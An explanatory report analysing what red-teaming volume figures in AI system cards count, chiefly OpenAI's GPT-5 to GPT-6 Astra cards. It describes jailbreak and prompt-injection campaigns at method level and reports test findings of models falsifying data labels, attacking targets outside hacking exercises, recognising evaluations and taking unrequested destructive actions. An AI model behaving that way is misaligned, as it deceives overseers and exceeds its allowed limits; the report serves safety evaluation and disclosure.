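# Red-teaming volume figures in frontier AI system cards: what they count and what they disclose

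## What is red-teaming, and what do its numbers count?

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests, risks and safeguards. Many cards cover red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make an AI system fail or cause harm. Developers often attach a volume figure to this work, which is a count of hours, testers, prompts, attempts or conversations. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports more than 5,000 hours of red-teaming by over 400 outside testers and experts. The meaning of a volume figure depends on how the developer organised the testing and when in the process somebody took the count.

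### System cards and their readers

Developers write their own cards and use different names for them. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), OpenAI and Meta publish "system cards", while Google puts similar material into "model cards". Anthropic also used "model card" at the time of Claude 2, as in its *Model reporting and information sharing*. In *System Card* (2025), Simon Willison, an independent developer who blogs about these documents, put the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 at 120 pages, nearly three times the length of the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic (2026) condenses its cards into short summaries on a website. Cards can also change after release, as OpenAI's did when it added a section to the GPT-5 card in April 2026, more than eight months after publishing it.

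Researchers who grade the developers also read system cards. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scores Anthropic's openness in its *Anthropic Transparency Report*, using the Claude 4 card as evidence. The Norwegian research institute Simula compared a later Anthropic card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, partly because these depend on Anthropic's internal test frameworks. Volume figures are probably even harder to check, since only the developer and its contractors have the timesheets.

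### Who attacks, and what they attack

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own troops and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team represented the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams to test the security of classified systems. A red team in this older sense questioned a whole plan, including the assumptions behind it. Majumdar and colleagues criticize AI developers for mostly narrowing the practice to a search for flaws in a finished model.

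Unlike red-teaming, a benchmark uses a fixed set of questions to measure kinds of harm that somebody has already defined. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's red team as exploring unfamiliar harms for which no benchmark exists yet. This matters for counting because a red team has no fixed list to finish, whereas a benchmark of 500 questions is complete after 500 answers.

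Internal testers work for the developer. External testers come from outside, though the developer usually still picks and instructs them. They may be domain experts, such as biologists or former police officers, or crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through an online marketplace. A crowdworker can tell whether a chatbot has been insulting but will find it harder to judge whether its chemistry is correct. A total of testing hours doesn't distinguish a chemist's time from a crowdworker's.

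Software can also generate attacks. Microsoft's team built an automation tool, PyRIT, after the number of products and risks made fully manual testing impractical. By October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Many exercises combine the two methods: people write the first prompts and a model produces variations on them. A program can produce conversations far faster than a person, so a large conversation count may reflect little human thought per conversation.

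Red-teaming exercises also differ in their target. Testers may attack the bare model or the safeguard stack, which includes the model's own refusals and the classifiers, monitors and account bans around it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works on all or nearly all the forbidden requests in a test set. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attack that works on the model alone may fail against the finished product, and that testers who ignore the parts around the model, such as input filters and databases, will likely miss weaknesses there.

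### The steps of a campaign

Red-teaming usually proceeds in campaigns, which are organised exercises that each have their own testers, target, instructions and period. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest public account of how a large developer runs one.

OpenAI chooses testers by starting with the open questions about a model and with a threat model, a working idea of who might do what harm to whom. It gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour for GPT-4, and put more weight on misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. It then decides which version of the system to give the testers, and every option has a drawback.

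| Version under test | What the testing can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Early model, no safeguards | Raw capabilities, before safety work | The safety of the eventual product |
| Early model, some safeguards | Protections inside the model, such as refusals | The safety of the eventual product |
| Pre-release model with model and system safeguards | Some of the protections around the model as well | Possibly policy enforcement, detection and response |
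| Released product | The full protection that users meet | Any warning before users get access |

Testers then receive instructions, which may describe the model, its known limits and the most important risk areas, or leave testers free to explore. This choice greatly affects the results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found thirteen dimensions on which the instructions differ. For example, an exercise may last thirty minutes or two weeks, and may offer a fixed fee or prizes. They argue that coverage, the share of a system's failure types that testing has found, depends largely on how the exercise is designed, because testers seldom find harms they were not asked to look for. In their view, a success rate cannot be interpreted without the instructions testers were given. The same objection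 applies to the total hours spent testing.

The interface also affects the count. With programmatic access, a tester can run scripts that send many prompts. Testing through the consumer product is closer to ordinary use. OpenAI has also used feedback platforms that display several answers to one prompt side by side. With any interface, testers document their findings, usually in a set format: the prompt, the response, the category of harm, a risk level and the reasons for it.

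After the campaign, OpenAI's staff decide whether each example breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, they can write a new one or change how the model should behave. Some findings then become repeatable evaluations. For DALL-E 3, testers had found gaps around misleading images, among other things. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on theirs, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the system refused or rewrote the requests. Such tests are useful and easy to rerun on later models, but a large prompt count from them mostly reflects repeated tests for problems already found.

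Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several limits of red-teaming. Findings go out of date as the developer updates the model. Campaigns take a lot of time and money, and the work can harm testers, who have to think like attackers and read disturbing material. Testers with early access may gain an unfair lead in research or business. Details of a jailbreak can help people who want to misuse the model, which gives developers a reason to publish less than they know. As models improve, testers need more expertise to judge answers and may need more effort to break the model, so an hour of testing may well reveal less on a new model than on an old one.

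The paper also lists things a developer might disclose about its testing: the versions tested and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds, and selected examples that influenced decisions. The list does not include hours or headcounts.

### One finding, from attempt to fix

Suppose a developer hires 40 outside testers to attack a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. One of them, a nurse, has a conversation in which the chatbot recommends a dose that the developer's policy forbids. That conversation counts as one attempt, meaning one try at producing a failure. It would still count as one attempt if the nurse had sent only one prompt or if the chatbot had not broken the policy.

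The nurse submits the conversation for review, which makes it a report. Nobody has yet removed duplicates or mistakes. A reviewer then repeats the conversation, sees the same forbidden answer and marks the report as a validated finding. Six other testers found the same weakness when asking about other drugs, so the reviewer puts all seven reports into one failure type, a group of reports that share an underlying weakness. The safety team grades the severity of the failure type. Engineers then change the safeguards and run the seven conversations again, with new variations, to see whether the fix works.

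A real finding can get stuck at any of these points. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and separate product teams have to develop the remedies. Majumdar and colleagues want developers to track every issue, rank it, repair it and check that the repair has not caused a new problem; otherwise, they argue, red-teaming is a performance. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) compares AI red-teaming with cybersecurity, where reports exist to alert the affected parties and prompt repairs. It argues that AI red teams often lack explicit mechanisms of accountability.

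For the whole invented campaign the tallies might look like this:

| Step | Tally | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 40 testers, 600 hours | Effort spent |
| Attempts | 3,000 conversations | Effort spent |
| Reports | 150 | Failures found |
| Validated findings | 90 | Failures found |
| Failure types | 12 | Failures found |
| Severity grades | 2 severe, 10 minor | Failures found |
| Fixes | 9 types repaired, 3 still open | Risk remaining, in part |
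| New attacks after the fixes | 8 successes in 1,000 attempts | Risk remaining, in part |

### Effort, failures and remaining risk

Volume figures belong to the top two rows. They measure effort and would be the same if the testers had found nothing. The number of failures found is a separate figure that depends heavily on where the developer stops counting, so a developer could truthfully report either 150 failures or 12 from the same campaign.

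The attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader counts as successful, has a similar weakness because it can change with the grader even when the chatbot stays the same. If every report came from a separate attempt, the first round's rate is 150 out of 3,000, or 5%, when testers grade their own attempts. It is 90 out of 3,000, or 3%, when only the reviewers' verdict counts.

Readers of a system card would most like to know the risk remaining, which is the hardest of the three to measure. It consists of the three open failure types, the eight successes after the fixes, and the failures that nobody found. If *k* is the number of failure types found and *K* the number present in the system, then coverage is *k*/*K*. With *k* at 12, the campaign has found 80% of the failure types and missed three if *K* is 15, but has found only 20% and missed 48 if *K* is 60. Nobody knows *K*, and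 the 600 hours and 3,000 conversations are equally consistent with either value.

Some numbers that appear near the red-teaming figures in a system card don't measure red-teaming. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions targeted red-teaming and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners in the same sentence. Those partners commented on real uses of the model and were not asked to attack it, so it would be a mistake to count them as red-teamers.

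### An early count that came with its data

Developers can publish more than the total number of attacks. Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic had 324 crowdworkers in the United States attack its language models. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released the resulting 38,961 attacks in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Each attack was a conversation, usually of one to four turns. At each turn, the worker saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one, which gave every attempt two chances to succeed. Afterwards, the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

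Each entry in the dataset includes the transcript, the model's size and type, the worker's rating and plan of attack, an automated harm score and an anonymous ID for the worker. Anyone can use these fields to break down the total. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Some of them reused a template with a word or two changed, which made sense because they were paid per set of five conversations, but it inflated the count. Of all the attacks, 17,739 (about 46%) targeted one of the twelve model variants because Anthropic needed those conversations to train a model that scores harmfulness. The study's main comparisons between models still held up when Ganguli and colleagues controlled for differences between workers.

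The number of successes is less reliable. The workers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful. Reviewers reread a sample of 1,000 attacks, and the paper describes their agreement on what counted as a success as "poor to fair". Agreement among the reviewers and the original attackers, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 on a plain yes or no. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Anthropic also did not know which workers had the expertise to judge answers on subjects such as explosives.

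The crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 an attack, and their attacks left gaps. The models were trained partly on computer code, but the researchers saw no attacks on their ability to write it. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, also found kinds of successful attack that were not among the 38,961.

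## Which volume figures have developers published?

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it measured its red-teaming in people and hours. A year earlier, it had reported 65 testers for the last phase of red-teaming on GPT-4o. In its 2026 system cards, OpenAI mostly counts other things, such as computing time, simulated emails and tasks replayed from its employees' work. It gives no count for several human red-teaming campaigns described there.

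Many of the newer figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the flagship model the company released on 3 September 2026. An appendix of 29 September covers dots, a product whose always-on agents run on Astra and use a person's email and other tools. The 2026 cards also include results from outside organisations such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body; Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage by AI models; and Gray Swan, which develops automated red-teaming tools.

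The table lists counts from OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Astra. "Not stated" means OpenAI describes the testing but gives no number.

| Model and date | Who or what did the testing | Amount of testing | Result reported with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | UK AISI experts, on cyber safeguards | 6 hours; testers not stated | One universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Expert red-teamers, on biology and cyber safeguards | Testers and hours not stated | Final version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks |
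| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Automated search for universal jailbreaks | Over 700,000 GPU-hours | No number of jailbreaks beside the figure |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | One part of the automated red-teaming | About 200,000 GPU-hours | No separate result for this part |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Four unnamed private organisations | Testers, hours and attempts not stated | No jailbreak met OpenAI's criteria |
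| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark | 1,810 attacks | Estimated 8.5% success rate across 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research, on deception and sabotage | 3 days, including 10,000 baseline runs of one task | False data labels in 17 of those runs |
| dots, September 2026 | Automated attack emails | 16,600 emails in 100 runs | No successes |
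| dots, September 2026 | Automated attacks revised after each failure | 2,638 attempts in 100 chains | No successes |
| dots, September 2026 | Internal and external human testers | Testers, hours and attempts not stated | Weaknesses found, confirmation rules changed |

Hardly any two rows share a unit, and where they do, the numbers still don't measure the same thing.

### Computing time

In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. OpenAI gives its totals in "A100e" GPU-hours, which presumably means hours on Nvidia's A100 chip or the equivalent on other chips. A thousand A100s would take about 29 days to do 700,000 GPU-hours of work.

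OpenAI had already published the same figure in its card for the GPT-5.6 preview, where it also said that testing would continue during the preview. Both cards may well be accurate, since "over 700,000" would still be true of a higher total. But readers can't tell from the two figures how much testing the preview period added.

The figure for Astra is 200,000, which doesn't show that OpenAI tested its more dangerous model less than GPT-5.6. OpenAI describes the figure as an estimate for "one measured portion" of the automated red-teaming. It includes only the computing used by the model under attack, not by the models that wrote the attacks or helped with them. The two figures are comparable only if the GPT-5.6 total left out the same things. OpenAI adds that newer attackers, such as its automated red-teaming agent GPT-Red, get more out of the same amount of computing.

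Even if developers counted GPU-hours the same way, their figures would be hard to compare, because GPU-hours depend on how much compute the target model uses. Suppose one attack takes two GPU-minutes on a small model and twenty on a large one that reasons at length before it answers. Ten thousand attacks would take about 333 GPU-hours on the small model and 3,333 on the large one, for the same red-teaming effort.

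In much of OpenAI's internal red-teaming on Astra, testers could use the model's private reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies, which outside attackers don't see. OpenAI argues that this access makes weaknesses easier to find. If so, an hour of its testing would find more of them than an hour of the same testing without that access.

The automated work on Astra included retesting old jailbreaks, trying variations on them and searching for new ones. OpenAI found no material regressions on the old jailbreaks it retested, and the variations produced no successful exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) on the benchmark it used. The search for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI says it put mitigations in place. It doesn't say how many new jailbreaks it found or how the 200,000 GPU-hours were divided between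 old attacks and new ones. With those two numbers, a reader could estimate how much computing it took to find each new jailbreak.

### Hours and days

The 5,000 hours reported for GPT-5 are a total of effort, while the six hours in the GPT-5.5 card are the time UK AISI's experts took to develop a universal jailbreak. OpenAI reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query the company had supplied, including in longer exchanges where the model acts as an agent. A short time to jailbreak suggests weak safeguards, whereas a low total of effort would suggest only that testing was limited.

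Other hour figures in these cards do not measure red-teaming. Astra took 29 hours to develop a working attack on a web browser and another 12 to adapt it to the official release. OpenAI was measuring how well the model could hack, and its human experts only supervised and checked the results. The 20-hour figure in the GPT-5.5 card, for a simulated attack on a corporate network, is an estimate of how long the attack would take a human expert.

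Apollo tested Astra for three days, and on two of them it had high-throughput access to a version whose reasoning it could read. One task simulated research on the welfare of AI models. Apollo ran it 10,000 times in its basic form and 20,000 times with prompts that explained the harm inaccurate data would do. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of the basic runs (0.17%) and in none of the others. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model that OpenAI uses for comparison throughout the card, did so in 36 of 100 runs.

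A hundred runs were enough to show that GPT-5.6 Sol had a problem, but it is much less clear what the 30,000 runs show about Astra. Apollo found references to being evaluated in Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Because of this and the short testing window, Apollo didn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. More runs of the same kind would have made the rates more precise but would not have addressed that objection.

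UK AISI got very different results from two tests of Astra with about 500 samples each, so a card that gave only the sample count would not distinguish them. Both tests placed the model in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be available by accident, and checked whether it attacked targets outside the exercise. It did so in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly.

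### Attacks, attempts and runs

Gray Swan tested Astra for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. It used 1,810 attacks curated from its own testing arenas in early 2026. Curated attacks are presumably stronger than average ones, so comparing the 1,810 with the 38,961 in Anthropic's crowdworker dataset makes little sense.

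OpenAI reports attack success rates of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both are estimates of the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the harmful behaviours in the test. The rate for a single attempt would be lower, so a developer that reported only that rate could make its model look safer than Astra on the same attacks even if it were no safer.

In OpenAI's tests of dots, each run delivered 500 simulated emails to an agent, of which 334 were harmless and 166 were attacks written by GPT-Red. The attacks aimed to make the agent disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. OpenAI completed 100 valid runs and saw no successful attacks. The volume of this test could be given as 100 runs, 16,600 attack emails or 50,000 emails in total.

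It is probably safest to count this test as 100 runs, because the 166 attacks in a run all reach the same agent, and an agent that has flagged one suspicious email may be more likely to flag the next. OpenAI also ran a version that avoids this problem. In each of 100 chains, GPT-Red repeatedly revised a single email in response to the agent's behaviour, and each revision went to a fresh agent that had not seen the earlier ones. The chains produced 2,638 valid attempts, or about 26 per chain, and none succeeded.

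People inside and outside OpenAI also tested dots, but OpenAI gives no numbers for this testing. The testers found that the agents generally did not send data to outside domains, but they also found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked users for confirmation. OpenAI rewrote its confirmation rules and retested selected scenarios. It was still working on known vulnerabilities at launch, which it considered acceptable because the attacks usually needed a lot of preparation and were often hard to reproduce.

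None of the more than 19,000 automated attacks succeeded, while human testing, which has no published count, led to changes in the product. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the automated tests may have run after the rules changed, in which case the human testers deserve some credit for the result. Still, ranking the two efforts by published volume would put human testing last.

OpenAI says that the four private organisations that tested Astra for jailbreaks also found none that met its criteria. To qualify, an attack had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies block, and OpenAI then assessed how far it had degraded the model's abilities. The organisations could therefore have found lesser jailbreaks that didn't count. They combined human and automated methods and had better access than ordinary users, including feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. But readers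 can't tell how many people did the testing or how long they spent on it.

System cards report some red-teaming only as a score, with no volume figure. For Astra, OpenAI assembled a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra refused to give unsafe help on 97.3% of the prompts in the high-risk biology category, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that the gap is partly due to the prompts having been designed to work on the older models. To check that Astra hadn't merely learned to resist familiar attackers, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that wasn't used to produce the training data.

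### The 54,000 coding tasks

Astra's card reports a figure of 54,218 for tasks taken from OpenAI employees' past use of Codex, the company's coding agent. Nobody in the exercise was trying to make Astra fail, but this is the easiest number in the card to mistake for a red-teaming total. In the safety overview, OpenAI mentions "more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks" shortly after describing its jailbreak testing.

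OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation. It took each old conversation up to the final turn and had Astra produce a new ending. A separate AI system simulated the tools Astra tried to use and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace. A monitor then graded each ending from 0 to 4 for misaligned behaviour. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

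| Model | Tasks | Flags at level 3 or above | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54,218 | 73 | 0.135% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54,218 | 34 | 0.063% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, later comparison | 50,319 | 66 | 0.131% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 50,319 | 42 | 0.083% |

The simulation needs many tasks because serious flags are rare. At Astra's rate, a thousand tasks would produce less than one serious flag on average, which is far too few to compare two models. Red-teamers can learn a lot from a few dozen conversations because they deliberately look for failures, while a simulation of ordinary work only captures failures that happen to occur.

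Simulated tasks also have to resemble ordinary work. To test this, OpenAI showed another model pairs of real and simulated endings and asked which was real. The model picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI also searched the tested models' reasoning for signs that they suspected an evaluation. It found them in 9.6% of Astra's simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the 53% reduction in the full set.

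In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reported a level 3 rate of 0.01% from a similar simulation but not the number of tasks behind it, so the Astra card is an improvement. Comparing the older rate with later ones can't show whether models got worse, because the conversations were different and OpenAI has since widened its monitoring from 6 categories of misalignment to 11.

### Experts who were not red-teamers

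Headcounts can mislead in a similar way. The GPT-5.5 card gives no headcount for its external red-teaming campaigns, which makes it easier to mistake its figure of nearly 200 early-access partners for the number of red-teamers.

Astra's card describes several groups of experts who did work other than attacking the model. OpenAI invited 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders to a two-day workshop on how people might misuse AI in biology. It surveyed 14 outside experts to help set warning thresholds for its new biology tests. Another 12 experts with PhDs answered questions from an existing test to provide a human score for comparison. These groups include up to 51 people in total, but that figure doesn't measure red-teaming.

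The term "red-teaming" can be misleading, because it sometimes refers to attacks the model carries out. The card's 76.9% result for "cyber red-teaming" measures how often Astra completed such tasks for vetted users with special access for defensive work. Astra was also the attacker when Irregular, a security company, set it 226 hacking challenges, of which it solved 86.

The GPT-5.5 card names five outside bodies: UK AISI, Apollo, Irregular, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Most of them measured what the model could do or how it tended to behave. SecureBio, for instance, did not systematically assess whether the safeguards could withstand jailbreaks. For Astra, it tested the safeguards against a set of biology requests, and they refused 82.9% of the requests they were supposed to refuse. Because OpenAI does not name the four organisations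 that did the dedicated jailbreak testing, it is hard for anyone to ask them how long they spent on it.

### From people to machines

OpenAI has published volume figures no less often over these releases, but the prominent ones have shifted toward measuring automated testing. GPT-5's headline figure was in people and hours. GPT-5.5 had no such total, and for GPT-5.6 and Astra the largest totals for attacks on the models were in GPU-hours. These releases cover one company over little more than a year, so they can't show what the rest of the industry is doing.

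It also does not show that OpenAI has replaced its human testers. In the preview card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that expert humans and external testers looked for gaps alongside the automated search. It also calls its safeguard testing "more intensive than for any earlier release". Those earlier releases include GPT-5. Outsiders cannot check that claim from the published totals because there is no way to convert person-hours to GPU-hours.

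Automation also makes it less clear when to stop counting. A campaign with human testers has an end date, but OpenAI planned to keep its automated red-teaming of GPT-5.6 running for as long as the model was in use. Human testing can also continue after release. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI launched a bounty programme in which selected researchers try to find a universal jailbreak for the model's biology safeguards. Totals in a card published on release day exclude this later work.

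Later totals may appear elsewhere. The figures for dots were added to the Astra card 26 days after the model's release. OpenAI has since added to its *Deployment safety* page a separate card for GPT-6 Cyber, an addendum to the Astra card for GPT-6.1 Terra and an October update for two smaller GPT-6 models. Anyone who wanted a single figure for the GPT-6 family would have to combine the figures from all of these documents without counting any test twice.

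## What did the 5,000 hours behind GPT-5 consist of?

The total for GPT-5 combines many separate campaigns. OpenAI reports "more than 5,000 hours of work from over 400 external testers and experts", an average of about 12.5 hours each. The same system card describes the individual campaigns, so readers can try to break the total down. In the table, o3 is OpenAI's previous reasoning model, and the API is the interface through which software developers use a model.

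| Effort | People | Time | Attempts | Failures reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent attack planning | 25 | Not stated | Not stated | None listed; comparison with o3 |
| Prompt injection in ChatGPT | Two groups, sizes not stated | Two weeks | Not stated | 47 |
| Biological weapons, comparison with o3 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None listed; comparison with o3 |
| Biological weapons, scored answers | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None listed; comparison with o3 |
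| Biological weapons, through the API | 19 | About 380 hours over 10 days | Not stated | 46 |
| FAR.AI, through the API | Not stated | 80 hours over one week | Not stated | Several partial weaknesses |
| Gray Swan, biological weapons | Not stated | Not stated | 28,367 | 277 |
| Microsoft, 18 areas of harm | Over 70 | Several weeks | Almost a million conversations | Not stated |
| UK AISI, biological safeguards | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Several jailbreaks, one past every layer |

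OpenAI states hours for only two of these nine efforts. Those two total 460 hours, or about 9% of the 5,000 if that figure includes both.

### 5,000 hours or 9,000?

The total seems to have changed since the card came out on 7 August 2025. CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025), a news article published the following week, quotes the same sentence with "more than 9,000 hours". So does *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a review of the card on the web forum LessWrong, which calculates 22.5 hours per tester and says more would have been better. Both quotations give the same "over 400" testers. The current card still carries its original date. OpenAI labels the section it added in April 2026 as an addition but does not label the new total as a change.

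In the system card, the 5,000 hours cover all the red-teaming campaigns, including those on violence and prompt injection, but OpenAI has also used the figure for narrower sets of tests. On launch day, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) mentioned 5,000 hours of red-teaming with partners such as UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in its passage on biological risk. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gave "5000+" hours for three campaigns on biological safeguards, apparently not counting UK AISI's own work.

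The 9,000 hours may have been the total for all campaigns, and the 5,000 the part spent on biology. If so, "more than 5,000" is true of the total but understates it, and the average of 12.5 hours would be meaningless because the hours and the people would come from different sets of campaigns. The 9,000 figure may also have been a mistake that OpenAI corrected. Readers can't tell from the card which explanation is right.

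### Blind comparisons with o3

Some of the testing was meant to compare GPT-5 with an older model, o3, as well as to find new failures. For the campaign on violent attacks, OpenAI recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security. Their messages went to both o3 and gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5, and the testers saw both answers without knowing which model wrote which. They rated the answers throughout each conversation and gave a detailed assessment at the end.

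These testers judged gpt-5-thinking the safer model 65.1% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 63.7% to 66.5%. In a similar campaign on biological weapons, testers who held or were studying for PhDs judged it safer 60.0% of the time, with an interval of 53.2% to 66.9%.

OpenAI doesn't say how many comparisons the testers made, but we can estimate the number roughly from the intervals. If *n* independent comparisons produce a win rate *p*, the 95% interval extends about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) on either side. An interval of plus or minus 1.4 points around 65.1% implies about 4,450 comparisons, while the much wider interval in the biology campaign implies only about 200. The real numbers could be quite different, since ratings from one conversation aren't independent and OpenAI adjusted the results for differences between conversations and testers. Still, the biology campaign probably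 involved far fewer comparisons, even though biology and chemistry was the only area where OpenAI treated GPT-5 as a high-capability model needing special safeguards.

OpenAI calls the effect in the violence campaign large, citing a Cohen's *h* of 0.61, a measure of the distance between two proportions. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The 0.61 also comes from comparing the 65.1% for gpt-5-thinking with the 34.9% for o3, and these two shares necessarily add up to 100%. Comparing the 65.1% with an even split gives an effect of about 0.31.

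A win rate can't show how dangerous either answer was, so *GPT-5s Are Alive* argues for rating every answer on a scale of danger instead. OpenAI attributes the result partly to the amount of detail in the answers and partly to a training method called safe completions, which teaches the model to give the safe part of an answer where it can. An answer with less detail may win the comparison and still be too detailed to be safe.

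The other biology results come closer to measuring danger. In one campaign, testers worked with one model at a time and tried to get the highest possible scores on ten rubrics for how much harmful information an answer contains. OpenAI describes the two models' scores as relatively similar, with o3 often disclosing slightly more.

OpenAI also ran both models on a fixed set of difficult prompts from an earlier campaign by biologists. With no other safeguards in place, gpt-5-thinking avoided unsafe answers on 92.1% of them and o3 on 82.9%, so the newer model failed less than half as often. All the results favour gpt-5-thinking, but the size of its advantage is unclear because it looks small on the rubrics and substantial on the fixed prompts.

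### From reports to serious findings

The API campaign is the only one for which OpenAI gives both a headcount and hours. OpenAI hired 19 people with PhDs in biological fields to look for jailbreaks over ten days. About half had substantial experience attacking earlier OpenAI models, and the others had backgrounds in computational biology. The group worked about 380 hours, or 20 hours each, and reported 46 potential jailbreaks.

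OpenAI calculates that each report took about 8.2 hours. It judged that only 3 of the 46 reports contained specific, actionable information of practical use for developing biological weapons. That is one for every 127 hours of work. OpenAI says its generation monitor, a separate AI system that checks answers before users see them, would have blocked all three.

On average, experts took 8 hours to find something worth reporting and 127 hours to get something dangerous out of the model. Both averages are correct, but a card that gave only the first would make the model look much easier to misuse than it is.

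The 127-hour figure is also very uncertain because it rests on three cases. If such findings turned up at random at a steady rate, three in 380 hours would be consistent with a true average of anywhere from about 43 to 610 hours per finding. Neither average measures how long one person working alone would need, because the testers shared a Slack channel and built on each other's discoveries. Some of the 46 reports may therefore describe the same weakness, and OpenAI doesn't sort them into failure types.

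In the prompt-injection campaign, two outside groups spent two weeks looking for weaknesses in ChatGPT's connectors, which link it to services such as email, and in the protections around them. They reported 47 findings, and OpenAI considered 10 notable. The company changed its safeguards before release and planned further work on other risks. OpenAI doesn't explain what made a finding notable, so the difference between 10 out of 47 and 3 out of 46 doesn't show that prompt injection was the more serious problem.

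Gray Swan also used automated attacks to test the model's resistance to prompt injection. According to *GPT-5s Are Alive*, these succeeded 6% of the time with one attempt and 56.8% of the time within ten. Ten independent attempts at 6% each would succeed at least once about 46% of the time (1 − 0.94¹⁰), so the attempts probably weren't independent, and later attacks may have improved on earlier ones.

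FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 80 hours testing the API over one week. At the biologists' rate, that would have produced about ten reports and probably no more than one dangerous answer. OpenAI says FAR.AI found several partial weaknesses and one general jailbreak technique that got past part of the safeguards. FAR.AI also found a potential attack that bypassed the monitoring system but produced much worse answers. OpenAI therefore concluded that none of FAR.AI's jailbreaks both evaded every layer of the safeguards and produced high-quality output.

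FAR.AI's account sounds more serious. Its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reported that FAR.AI had fully bypassed all the real-time safeguards and that OpenAI had mitigated the vulnerability before release. The two accounts may well describe the same attack, since FAR.AI doesn't mention the quality of the answers and "real-time safeguards" presumably excludes later measures such as account bans. FAR.AI also found the new safeguards stronger than those on o3. Even so, someone who read only the card wouldn't learn that 80 hours of outside work had exposed a problem serious enough to address before launch.

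### Gray Swan's 28,367 attempts

Gray Swan also runs an online arena where people try to break AI models. Its participants made 28,367 attempts to get gpt-5-thinking to give harmful answers on the ten biology rubrics. They submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, for an attack success rate of 0.98%. The reports fell into six groups of similar jailbreaks.

Each failure type averaged about 46 reports and 4,700 attempts. If the grouping is sound, most of the 277 reports were further examples of a weakness someone else had already reported.

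OpenAI reviewed ten examples of each type and found that the generation monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60. The other two were harmless outputs that the grading rubrics had wrongly counted as successes, so the monitor would have stopped every genuine jailbreak in the sample. But the sample is small. Even if the examples were typical, up to about 5% of such jailbreaks could get through, or about 14 of the 277.

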